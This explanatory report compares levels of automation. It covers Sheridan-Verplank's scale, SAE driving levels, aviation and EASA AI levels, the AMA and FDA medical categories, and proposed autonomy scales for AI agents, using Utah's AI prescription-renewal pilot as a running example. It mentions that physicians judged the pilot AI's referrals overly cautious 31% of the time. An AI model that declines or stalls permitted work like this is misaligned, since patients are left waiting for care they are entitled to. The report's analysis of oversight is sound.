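# Where to place AI between advisory tool and autonomous controller

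## What lies between an advisory tool and an autonomous controller

An advisory tool informs or recommends, while a person decides and acts. An autonomous controller decides and acts without a person approving or watching each action. Many arrangements lie between them, and engineers grade these by level of automation, which is how a person and a machine divide a task. They have done so since at least the 1970s, when two MIT researchers wanted a way to describe the control of undersea robots. The levels now matter for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take several steps towards a goal, because changing an agent's settings can move it from one level to another.

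### One task, four arrangements

A patient with high blood pressure needs a repeat prescription every 90 days, and each time someone has to decide whether the same drug and dose are still right. If an AI system questions the patient and checks the answers, a clinic could arrange the rest of the work in four ways.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who sends the renewal | Who can stop it | Who must notice an error |
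|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system recommends | Physician | Physician | Physician, by doing nothing | Physician, while writing the prescription |
| The system acts after approval | Physician | System | Physician, by refusing or not answering | Physician, when the request arrives |
| The system acts unless vetoed | System, if the physician stays silent | System | Physician, until the time runs out | Physician, before the time runs out |
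| The system acts alone | System | System | Nobody at the clinic before it goes out | Pharmacist, patient or a later auditor |

If the system sends the renewal after approval, the physician still decides whether it goes out. But writing a prescription takes some thought about the drug and the dose, whereas an approval prompt (a request that a person accept or reject an action before the system takes it) takes only a click. The veto arrangement goes further by letting the system act unless the physician objects. If the physician is at lunch, a system that needs approval sends nothing, and the patient may run out of tablets, while a system that waits only for a veto sends the renewal even if it is wrong.

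A programme in Utah covers most of this range by design. In January 2026 the state began letting Doctronic, a company with an AI health service, renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The launch announcement, Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called the software "autonomous AI". Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a physician to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The plan has no veto stage, so the table's veto row is hypothetical.

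Accounts differ on how long the approval stage lasts. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives 250 patients, while Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives 250 requests in each group of medicines, which would keep physicians approving renewals for much longer. Physicians were still approving renewals seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

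The staging led to a dispute in April 2026. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the programme, worried that the AI would authorise refills without enough clinical oversight. State officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was approving every renewal. The board was worried about the planned later stages, while the officials were describing the current one. The programme was not yet "autonomous" that spring, though the word fit the plan for its later stages.

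### Supervisory control and the ten levels

Most of these arrangements are forms of supervisory control, in which a person gives a computer instructions at intervals and receives reports from it, while the computer runs the moment-to-moment control loop through its own sensors and motors. For example, the operator of an MIT manipulator arm in the late 1970s could teach it to take a nut off a bolt by gripping the nut, turning it 180 degrees and pulling. If the pull met resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm went back and turned it again. The operator started the routine with a button and could interrupt it with another button or by pulling on the control stick, but did not steer the individual turns.

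*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed what was then known about controlling undersea machines remotely. The lasting part of the report is the following ten-level scale, shown here with the prescription example at the main steps.

1. The person does the whole job and leaves only the execution to the computer. A physician decides on a renewal, and the clinic's software transmits it.
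2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow. This is the AI that recommends.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. Utah's programme began here.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. This is the veto arrangement.
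7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did. Utah's plan reaches this level when physicians review every renewal after the fact.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it determines that the person should know.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all and, if it does the job, whether to tell anyone. Renewal software at this level might order more tablets for a patient who had not asked for any.

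The steps between levels are uneven. Levels 3 and 4 are hard to tell apart in practice, while the step from 5 to 6 changes what happens when nobody is paying attention. From level 7 upwards the machine does all the work, and the levels differ mostly in what the person is told about it.

The last stage of Utah's plan seems to fit three levels at once, and choosing one would settle very little. Doctronic must log every decision point and keep the logs open to review, which sounds like level 8. Physicians also read a monthly sample of 5 to 10% of renewals, so something close to level 7 applies to those. The software also refers a case to a physician when its own rules detect conflicting information or too much clinical complexity, which is level 9.

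The scale also assumes a single person on the human side, but Utah's programme involves several. A pharmacist sees that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a physician, and a patient can ask for a physician at any point. There is also a named prescriber, who may have no other role. The Utah Department of Commerce agreement protects from discipline a clinician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber", so a physician's name on one of these prescriptions is weak evidence that a physician decided anything.

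The scale also leaves unclear how much time a person has to intervene. In 1978, level 6 gave the person plenty of time to step in. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated the level as allowing a restricted time for a veto. A system that gives a physician two days to veto and one that gives ten seconds can both be rated level 6, though only the first leaves time to look anything up.

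### Four functions instead of one level

The larger change in that paper was to stop giving a task a single grade. Parasuraman and colleagues split a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation from fully manual to fully automatic. For a renewal they look like this:

- **Gathering information.** Doctronic's software reads a photograph of the pill bottle or label, queries a network that holds prescription records, and questions the patient about side effects and recent illnesses.
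- **Analysing it.** The software checks the patient's other medicines for interactions and compares the answers with clinical guidelines.
- **Choosing an action.** Someone or something settles whether to renew, refuse or ask a physician.
- **Carrying it out.** The prescription goes to the pharmacy.

Two imaginary clinics illustrate what a single grade leaves out. In both, software proposes a renewal and sends it once a physician approves, so both systems are at level 5 on the older scale.

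| Function | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software questions the patient and fetches the prescription record | A nurse phones the patient and opens the latest blood tests |
| Analysing it | Software checks for interactions and writes a summary | The nurse and physician read the results and enter their findings |
| Choosing an action | Software proposes, physician approves | Software proposes, physician approves |
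| Carrying it out | Software sends the prescription | Software sends the prescription |

Suppose a patient takes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that needs blood tests for safe use. A test has shown that the dose is too high, but nobody has passed this on. At Clinic A, the patient truthfully tells the software that the tests are up to date, and the physician sees a summary with no apparent problem and approves. At Clinic B, the nurse has the result open. Both physicians have the same power to refuse, but only the one at Clinic B has been told that the dose is too high.

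On paper, Utah's programme resembles Clinic A. Under the agreement, the software asks whether the patient has completed the appropriate laboratory tests. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public materials showing that the system can access the results or a physician's notes. They wrote that rules "cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

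This affects how to read the early results. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The company's higher figure, 97%, counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians thought so. The second physician reviewed cases that the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the figure. More importantly for the four functions, the physicians relied on information the AI had gathered, so their agreement is decent evidence about how the software chooses but much weaker evidence about whether it asked the right questions or got true answers.

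### Autonomy, capability and reach

Autonomy is what a system may do unsupervised, capability is what it can do well, and reach is which actions are open to it. A level of automation, even one set separately for each function, doesn't measure capability. A lawn sprinkler on a timer has complete autonomy but hardly any capability. When a chess engine coaches a player, the player still makes the moves, even though the engine's capability is superhuman.

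Someone has to grant an AI system its autonomy. State and federal laws do not ordinarily allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic could start only because Utah officials waived the requirements, which gave the software more autonomy without making it any better at medicine.

A different part of the agreement sets the software's reach. It lists 192 drugs, excludes controlled substances, and limits the software to 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of existing prescriptions, so the software cannot start or change a treatment. Doctronic also left out every injectable drug as a precaution, and hopes to add some later. Adding them would widen the software's reach even if a physician still approved every renewal. Having physicians review renewals afterward instead of approving them first would give the software more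 autonomy over the same list of drugs.

One adjustment can affect more than one of these. When the AI declined to renew and referred the case to a physician, the reviewers thought it overly cautious 31% of the time, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may improve the system's capability, but once physicians stop approving renewals in advance, it also increases the number of prescriptions that go out before any physician has seen them.

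Some schemes for rating AI agents already score these properties separately. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent on twelve dimensions, including autonomy. Two others cover parts of what this report calls reach, namely whether the agent can only read, edit, or execute transactions, and how many systems it can access. A top score on any dimension puts the agent in the highest risk tier, so an agent with full authority to execute transactions is in that tier even if it needs approval for every action. None of the dimensions measures how well the agent does its job. That is defensible in a scheme concerned with how much damage an agent could do, but a decision about delegation also requires an estimate of how often the agent will make mistakes.

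Any such estimate holds only under certain conditions. A system's operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work. A handoff is a transfer of control between machine and person, whether or not it is announced. For example, Doctronic's software passes a case to a physician when it finds a newer prescription at a different dose. The fallback is the person or system that must bring the task to a safe state when the original system fails or leaves its operating domain. In Utah the fallback is usually the physician, but if the software cannot confirm a patient's identity, the patient gets only an email address for technical support.

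A system's level of autonomy is separate from the share of work it completes. Between January and September 2026, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests, according to data that Doctronic gave the state and Nonalgorithmic reported. Some patients may have given up halfway, and others may have ended up with a physician. Any autonomy level assigned to the programme therefore applies to only about a quarter of the requests.

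### Three views and four questions

People who accept all of these distinctions still disagree about where to place AI. Some want a person to make or approve the important decisions and be able to stop the system. Others would define a narrow operating domain, test the system inside it, and then let it run there without needing a person as a check or backup. There is also a case for setting the level of automation separately for each function, so that a clinic might automate nearly all of the information gathering and leave the decision to a physician.

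Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions. The first is whether people can keep watching a system that is usually right. A physician who has approved 400 sound prescription renewals in a row still has to check the next one properly for the review to be meaningful. The second is whether people can take back control in time, which is harder in a car than with a prescription that can usually wait an afternoon. The third is whether human reviewers improve on the machine's decisions or approve its errors and overrule some of its good calls. The fourth is which properties of a task, such as how easily someone can undo a mistake, would justify leaving people out altogether.

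## How driving, aviation and medicine grade automation

Since Sheridan and Verplank published their ten levels, industries whose automation affects the public have developed their own schemes, because drivers, pilots and physicians need to know which tasks are still theirs. Driving has one scale that nearly everyone uses. Aviation has long regulated autopilots without a numbered scale and is now adding one for AI. In medicine, the best-known classes come from a billing manual, and a separate legal test determines whether the regulator examines the software.

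### Driving: who watches and who takes over

SAE International, an association of engineers, first published its levels of driving automation in 2014. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, sorts driving features into six levels. It starts from the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task does not include deciding where to go.

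Four tests then fix the level.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who is the fallback | Is the operating domain limited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | No |
| 1 | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2 | System does both | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Yes |
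| 4 | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | System | System | System | No |

A system counts as driving automation only if it performs its part of the driving on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking acts for just a moment, so a car with only that feature is at Level 0.

Ford's BlueCruise automates much of highway driving, but it is a Level 2 system because the driver is still responsible for watching the road. On certain mapped highways, the driver can take both hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph while the car steers, accelerates and brakes. A camera tracks the driver's eyes, and the car gives an alert if the driver looks away from the road for more than five seconds. Above 65 mph, the cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors have previously registered it as moving, so the driver has to notice a stopped car in the lane. Ford chose this because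 signs and bridges can look like stopped cars to the sensors, and braking hard for a bridge is also dangerous. The car has separate emergency braking, but Ford did not expect it to respond reliably to a stationary car at highway speed in the dark. These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), an investigation of two crashes into stopped vehicles.

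At Level 3 the system does the monitoring, so the driver need not supervise it or catch what it misses while it is working within its operating domain. Since 2017, German law has let drivers of such cars turn their attention away from the traffic, provided they stay ready to take over.

The person's remaining job at Level 3 is to act as the fallback. Suppose a Level 3 system is driving through a motorway traffic jam and comes to a crash scene it cannot handle. It issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person then steers around the wreckage. SAE International also expects the person to respond to an obvious mechanical failure, such as broken suspension, even without a request. So a driver answering emails is neglecting the job at Level 2 but may be doing nothing wrong at Level 3, while a driver who is asleep is neglecting it at both levels.

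At Level 4 the system is also responsible for the fallback, so it must be able to bring the car to a stable stop, or "minimal risk condition", without help. A Level 3 car may be able to do this some of the time. An interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, gave the example of a car that can pull onto the shoulder after a failure but needs the driver on a bridge without a shoulder, so it is still Level 3. Some Level 3 cars also stop in their lane when nobody responds to a request to take over, but SAE treats that as a way to limit harm after the human fallback has failed.

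A Level 4 motorway system may still alert the passenger that the motorway is about to end, but the passenger is not required to respond. If the passenger is asleep, the car parks itself somewhere safe. The system can also delay giving back control, whereas systems at Levels 1 to 3 must return it as soon as the person asks. SAE International gives the example of a convoy of cars driving very close together at high speed. A person who grabbed the wheel might cause a crash, so the system may leave the convoy before handing over control.

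Level 5 changes only the operating domain. The system must handle any road and weather that an ordinary driver could, though it may still pull over in a white-out snowstorm.

### What a driving level leaves out

A system at a higher SAE level is not necessarily more capable. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses closed off by barriers. A Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather has a much harder task. SAE International therefore treats a level as incomplete without its operating domain, and rejects fractions such as "Level 2.5". The domain matters for any argument about full delegation, because a company can reach Level 4 by improving the system or by shrinking the domain.

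The manufacturer assigns the level. According to SAE International, no set of tests can establish it, because it describes what the designers intend the person and the system to do. A prototype designed for Level 4 is Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it from behind the wheel, and a driver who is asleep in a Level 3 car is still officially the fallback. The scale is useful for settling who was responsible for a task, but it provides no evidence that anyone is doing it.

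In the 2026 edition of *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, SAE International tries to make the human's role clearer. In 2021 the short name of Level 3 was "Conditional Driving Automation", which told car buyers little about what they would have to do. The new wording is automated driving "with human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". This is clumsy, but a buyer can work out from it that they shouldn't sleep while the car is driving.

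J3016 has no legal force on its own, and SAE describes it as a taxonomy rather than a safety standard, but governments attach legal consequences to its levels. NTSB notes that the US highway safety regulator uses the levels in all of its publications and regulatory actions. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that China has published its first mandatory national safety standard for Levels 3 and 4. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) describes an international counterpart as the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems.

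When rules depend on the level of automation, manufacturers have a reason to care which level they choose. In 2020 Tesla told California officials that its system for steering on city streets was Level 2, which kept it outside the state's permit rules for autonomous vehicles. This fit the SAE definitions, since Tesla expected drivers to supervise. But as a result, a system that attempted most of what a driver does in a city faced lighter rules than a slow shuttle with nobody at the wheel.

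### Aviation: modes and the pilot's authority

An airliner's autopilot has modes instead of levels. Each mode has a target: a compass heading, an altitude, a rate of descent or a route that the crew has programmed. The pilots have to read a display that shows which modes are active, because the same input can have different effects in different modes.

In 1992 an Air Inter Airbus crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew probably wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that controlled the rate of descent. In that mode, the figure on the display meant 3,300 feet per minute, around four times as fast as they intended. The autopilot did the same share of the work in both modes, so the level of automation would not have alerted anyone to the difference.

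Under US rules, the pilot in command is always "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" on it. In large airliners, each pilot's controls must also include a quick way to disconnect the autopilot.

The extent of that authority depends partly on who built the aircraft. Since the A320 entered service in 1988, Airbus has built airliners whose computers limit the pilot's commands to keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and forces within which it can fly safely. In normal operation, holding the stick fully to one side banks the aircraft to 67 degrees and no further. Pulling it fully back will not stall the wings or load the airframe beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel resists once the bank passes 35 degrees, but the pilot can bank further by applying more force.

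Supporters of the Boeing approach can cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost control over the Pacific in 1985 and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled out at about five times the force of gravity (5 g), which bent the wings and tore off parts of the tail, and then landed in San Francisco. A 2.5 g limit might have prevented that recovery. A fair reply is that Airbus-style limits would also have resisted the roll that began the dive.

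The 2009 landing on the Hudson River supports both sides of the argument over hard limits. The Airbus's computers guarded against a stall, so the captain could pull back on the stick near the water with little risk of one. Investigators also found that the software had softened his last nose-up commands, so the aircraft hit the water with its nose lower than he had commanded. Pilots and engineers still disagree about such limits, and two accidents will not settle the question. But the accidents show that a person can be flying by hand, with full legal responsibility, while a machine has final control over certain actions, an arrangement that SAE's levels don't cover.

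Automatic landing divides the duties differently. When a "fail-passive" landing system develops a fault, it leaves the aircraft steady and on course, but the pilot must take over, usually by abandoning the landing. A "fail-operational" system has enough duplicate equipment to finish the landening after a fault close to the ground. This resembles the step from Level 3 to Level 4 in a car, because the machine becomes the fallback. But two trained pilots must still monitor the landing, whereas a driver on the SAE scale can stop monitoring at Level 3 while still serving as the fallback. Only emergency landing systems, which land a light aircraft when its pilot cannot, need no pilot.

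### Aviation's levels for AI

Machine learning has prompted European regulators to add numbers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI applications into three levels, each in two parts:

- **Level 1, assistance.** At 1A the AI gathers or analyses information. At 1B it also supports the choice of an action. The person decides and acts.
- **Level 2, human-AI teaming.** At 2A the AI carries out decisions and actions under the person's direction, and the person keeps full authority. At 2B it decides and acts under supervision, and can work with the person towards a shared goal. The person's authority is then only partial.
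- **Level 3, advanced automation.** At 3A the AI decides and acts, and the person steps in after an alert. At 3B nobody supervises.

The lower levels follow the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues separated, while the higher ones depend mainly on how much authority the person keeps. Grading by authority suits aviation, which has always put a named individual in command, but "partial" authority is such a broad term that two systems at level 2B could leave a pilot with very different powers.

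EASA's 2024 concept paper gives detailed guidance for Levels 1 and 2, including what developers should show about their training data and about the explanations the system gives the crew. In November 2025 the agency turned this work into its first formal rule proposal on AI, with comments open until February 2026. It planned a second proposal to adapt the general requirements to particular branches of aviation. The EU's AI Act leaves most of this to aviation law, but EASA's rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

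European aviation began with AI that helps pilots or works under their direction, and left Level 3 until later. Carmakers and their regulators were already dealing with driverless vehicles at the time.

### Medicine: the billing classes

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US physicians use to bill for their services. Since 2022 an appendix to the code set has sorted medical AI into three classes according to the work that the machine does:

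- **Assistive.** The software detects something that may matter, without analysing it or drawing a conclusion. It might outline a suspicious patch on a scan.
- **Augmentative.** The software analyses or measures, and produces a result with clinical meaning, such as the amount of plaque in an artery.
- **Autonomous.** The software interprets the data and reaches a clinical conclusion without a physician's involvement at the time.

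A physician must interpret the output of assistive and augmentative software and write a report. Autonomous software does not require this, and it has three levels. Level I software offers a diagnosis or a plan, which a physician must act to put into effect. Level II software starts the process and gives the physician an alert and a chance to override it. Level III software starts treatment, and a physician who disagrees must act to contest it.

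The AMA's levels therefore depend on what happens if the physician does nothing, as did the difference between approval and veto for a repeat prescription. This makes them more informative about a busy clinic than the three main classes are. "Autonomous" on its own covers both a diagnosis that waits in someone's inbox and a treatment that has already begun. SAE International avoids the word, partly because people had used it for Level 3 and above, and sometimes for every level.

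The classes exist to describe work for billing, so they do not establish that a product is safe or may be sold. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides both.

### Medicine: can the clinician check the advice?

The FDA regulates much medical software as a device, which can mean a review before the product goes on sale. In 2016 Congress passed a law exempting some decision-support software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets that law. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued three weeks earlier. The guidance is not binding, but developers rely on it to work out how the law applies to their products.

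Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exemption. It must not analyse medical images or signals from certain kinds of diagnostic equipment. The other three, which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out, are that its purpose must be:

- to display, analyse or print medical information;
- to support a health professional, or make recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition;
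- to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA regulates decision support software as a device unless it meets all four criteria for "non-device" decision support.

Independent review is the hardest requirement to meet. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide the intended use, the intended patients, the required inputs, and a plain account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The clinician also needs the relevant facts about the individual patient, including what is not known, according to an article in National Law Review.

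That last item would have helped the physician at the imaginary Clinic A, who approved the wrong thyroid dose. If the summary had stated that the blood test result was missing, the physician could have asked for it.

According to another article in National Law Review, the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a clinician can review the advice independently. A physician choosing a blood-pressure drug has time to read the supporting guidelines, but one who has just received a warning that a patient's heart may stop has to decide quickly whether to trust it. The same on-screen explanation could therefore be adequate in a clinic and useless in an emergency department. None of the other schemes connects a person's duty to check with the time available as directly, although SAE does require a Level 3 car to give its driver sufficient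 warning.

The 2026 guidance is looser in one respect, because it more explicitly permits software that gives a single recommendation, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. This makes practical sense, since some conditions have only one sensible treatment and a list of inferior options would waste the physician's time. But without a list to prompt a comparison, it is easier for the physician to accept the recommendation without considering alternatives, so the explanation that comes with it matters more.

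The exemption also sets a legal limit on what counts as an advisory tool. The software must advise a health professional who can weigh the advice, so software that prescribes without one, as Utah's pilot plans to do, could not qualify. But the test concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, so a product does not become a device because a physician accepts every recommendation without reading it. Similarly, a car's automation level does not change if the driver falls asleep.

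The FDA's test can also be stricter on software that the AMA places in a lower class. Software that only outlines a patch on a scan is assistive, the AMA's lowest class, but it cannot use the exemption because it analyses an image. A program that reads a patient's notes and recommends a specific drug takes over far more of the physician's reasoning, yet it may avoid device regulation if it explains its recommendation well.

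### The three fields compared

| | Driving | Aviation | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scale measures | How the driver and the system divide the driving task | For AI, how much help the system gives and how much authority the person keeps | For the AMA, how much interpretation the machine does; for the FDA, whether a clinician can check the advice |
| Who monitors | Driver up to Level 2, system from Level 3 | Pilots in airline service; nobody at EASA Level 3B | A physician interprets assistive and augmentative output; nobody has to do so at the time for autonomous software |
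| Who is the fallback | A person up to Level 3, the system from Level 4 | Pilots, though some systems can finish a landing after a fault | Usually the clinician who receives the result; neither scheme assigns the role |
| What limits the domain | Conditions that the manufacturer sets, except at Levels 0 and 5 | The aircraft's certification, its flight manual and the airline's approvals | For devices, the patients and uses that the FDA has authorised |
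| What legal consequence follows | None from SAE; national rules may apply from a given level | The pilot in command stays responsible; under EASA's approach, the level affects what developers must demonstrate | The AMA class affects billing; the FDA test decides whether device regulation applies |

The medical column has no entry for the fallback role. Engineers had to name a fallback for cars because a car needs one within seconds. A clinic can often wait, and a physician will usually handle whatever the software doesn't if the software only advises. That is less safe to assume once software starts treatment by itself.

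### Three systems at "Level 1"

The three schemes are most similar at Level 3 and have almost nothing in common at Level 1. A person in a Level 3 car can look away but must respond to a request to take over, and a person overseeing an EASA Level 3A system steps in after an alert. The AMA's Level III differs because the physician may have to notice the problem without any prompt.

Ford's adaptive cruise control, used without lane centring, is Level 1 on the SAE scale. It controls the accelerator and brakes directly. The driver steers, watches everything and must be ready to brake at any moment, including for stationary cars, which the system does not respond to above 65 mph.

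EASA has used a visual landing aid as an example of its Level 1. A camera and a neural network find the runway and work out the aircraft's position relative to it, and the pilot uses this guidance to fly the approach. Unlike the cruise control, the system does not move the controls, so a pilot who distrusts it can look out of the window and ignore it. If it fails, the pilot does not have to take back control. The danger is that the system gives a wrong position and the pilot believes it.

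The medical example is LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised in 2018 under the name IDx-DR. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the pictures, and the software returns a result without an eye specialist looking at them. LumineticsCore belongs to the AMA's autonomous class and fits Level I best, since someone still has to act on the result by referring the patient.

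Nobody at the clinic has a duty to check the software's reading, and most clinics that use it have nobody who could. In the trial that supported its authorisation, the software detected about 87% of patients who had more than mild disease. Patients who test negative are advised to repeat the test in 12 months, so a patient whose disease the software missed may have no reason to see an eye specialist before then.

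## How the scales have been applied to AI agents

Researchers have proposed several scales for AI agents, some borrowed from driving, but none has become a standard as J3016 did for cars. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that people who build and study agents still disagree even about what an agent is. The scales also measure different things, so the same coding agent can rank in the middle of one scale and at the top of another.

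### Five levels based on the user's role

The most detailed proposal, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), grades an agent by what its user does. Its example is an agent with a fixed model and fixed tools, working on the computer of a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and runs the work. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request, and takes no action of its own until the user approves it.
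- **Level 2, collaborator.** The user and the agent share the planning and the work. The user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis, and can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
- **Level 4, approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action signed off. The user can list in advance which actions need approval.
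- **Level 5, observer.** The agent does everything. The user can read its logs and has an emergency off-switch, but cannot give it any input.

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse, since the agent consults the user at both. At level 3 it might ask what a report should look like, while at level 4 it picks a format and asks the user to approve it. Feng and colleagues worry that a disengaged user will approve everything at level 4, and that the agent may not recognise which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

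They define the user as whoever made the initial request, which can be another AI system. An agent that waits for approval before every important step is therefore at level 4 even if a second agent gives the approval and no person is involved.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that it behaves at a given level and no higher. A government institute, a non-profit or a company would then run private tests and issue a digital certificate that other developers and their agents could read. Someone assembling a team of agents could use the certificates to avoid choosing only level 1 agents, which would all wait for instructions.

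Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer gave the agent a new tool for editing a database, the certificate might no longer hold, and the developer would have to renew it.

Feng and colleagues think that tests could establish an agent's level, although tests cannot establish a car's SAE level. The agent would first attempt a set of tasks alone and count as level 5 if it reached a chosen pass rate. If it failed, a helper would offer approvals in the next round, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passed.

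This test has trouble separating autonomy from capability, a distinction the whole framework depends on. Nobody answers requests for permission in the first round, so a capable agent that always stops to ask will fail, as will a weak agent that never asks but makes mistakes. The pass rate alone will not distinguish the two, but the records of each round should help. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues instead score the code that runs an agent for its impact and the oversight it allows. This method takes fewer resources but provides little information about how a user and an agent behave together.

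A certificate would also be weak evidence about risk. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a level 5 agent that can earn money alone is about as risky as a level 4 agent that needs only a click from its user to do the same.

### One coding agent on six scales

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug that applies discount codes twice. The agent finds the cause, edits the code and runs the tests on its own, then asks for approval before putting the fix on the live site. The developer can interrupt it at any time or edit the files directly.

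This is mostly level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, since the agent asks only about the consequential step. But the developer can also take over the work, which is a feature of level 2.

Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI*, rate an AI system's capability separately from its autonomy, which they treat as a choice about how to deploy the system. Their autonomy scale runs from level 0, with no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent at level 5. The shop's agent fits "expert", level 4, where the AI drives the work and a person guides it. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for an AI that helps when a person calls on it, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for a person whom the AI calls on.

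Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt the SAE levels into a scale that runs from no autonomy to full autonomy. They add three dimensions: how much the agent can affect its surroundings, how complex its goals are, and how wide a range of tasks it can do. The coding agent would probably rank in the upper middle for autonomy, because it does most of the job but depends on the developer for one step.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses only three levels for medical agents. At Level 1, the agent drafts and suggests, and a clinician confirms every decision. At Level 2, it breaks the task into parts and uses tools by itself, but a clinician reviews the results before anyone acts on them. At Level 3, it runs a whole workflow, from checking the quality of a scan to scheduling the follow-up, and calls on a person only for exceptions. According to the paper,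 no current system fully reaches Level 3. Level 2 is very wide, since it would include a coding agent that needs approval to go live as well as one that checks with the developer far more often.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) has a scale for tracking how much of AI research AI systems do, which rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works from end to end with little or no human involvement. At 3, the AI does large parts of the task and a person makes the decisions. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the output. The discount fix would be a 4. Because the scale rates tasks rather than agents, the same agent might get a 2 for deciding what the shop should build next.

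*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) keeps the five user roles for autonomy and adds a separate five-level scale for reach, which it calls agency. A level 1 agent works only with the text it receives. Level 2 adds safe local tools, and level 3 adds the ability to read outside sources. A level 4 agent can also make outside changes that are easy to undo, and a level 5 agent can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. The shop's agent has level 4 reach if the developer can quickly restore the old version of the site, and level 5 if the fix also sends refunds to customers.

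Now suppose the developer switches on automatic approval, so the fix goes live without anyone agreeing to it. None of the authors rated this agent, so the placements below are based on their definitions, and some of the placements are debatable.

| Scale | Agent needs approval to go live | Agent goes live without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 4 of 5, with some of level 2 | Still 4, if it asks for help when stuck |
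| Morris and colleagues | 4 of 5 | 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Upper middle | Near the top |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2 of 3 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | 4 of 5 | 4 if the developer still supervises, otherwise 5 |
| Safin and Balta | Autonomy 4, reach 4 or 5 | Autonomy 5, same reach |

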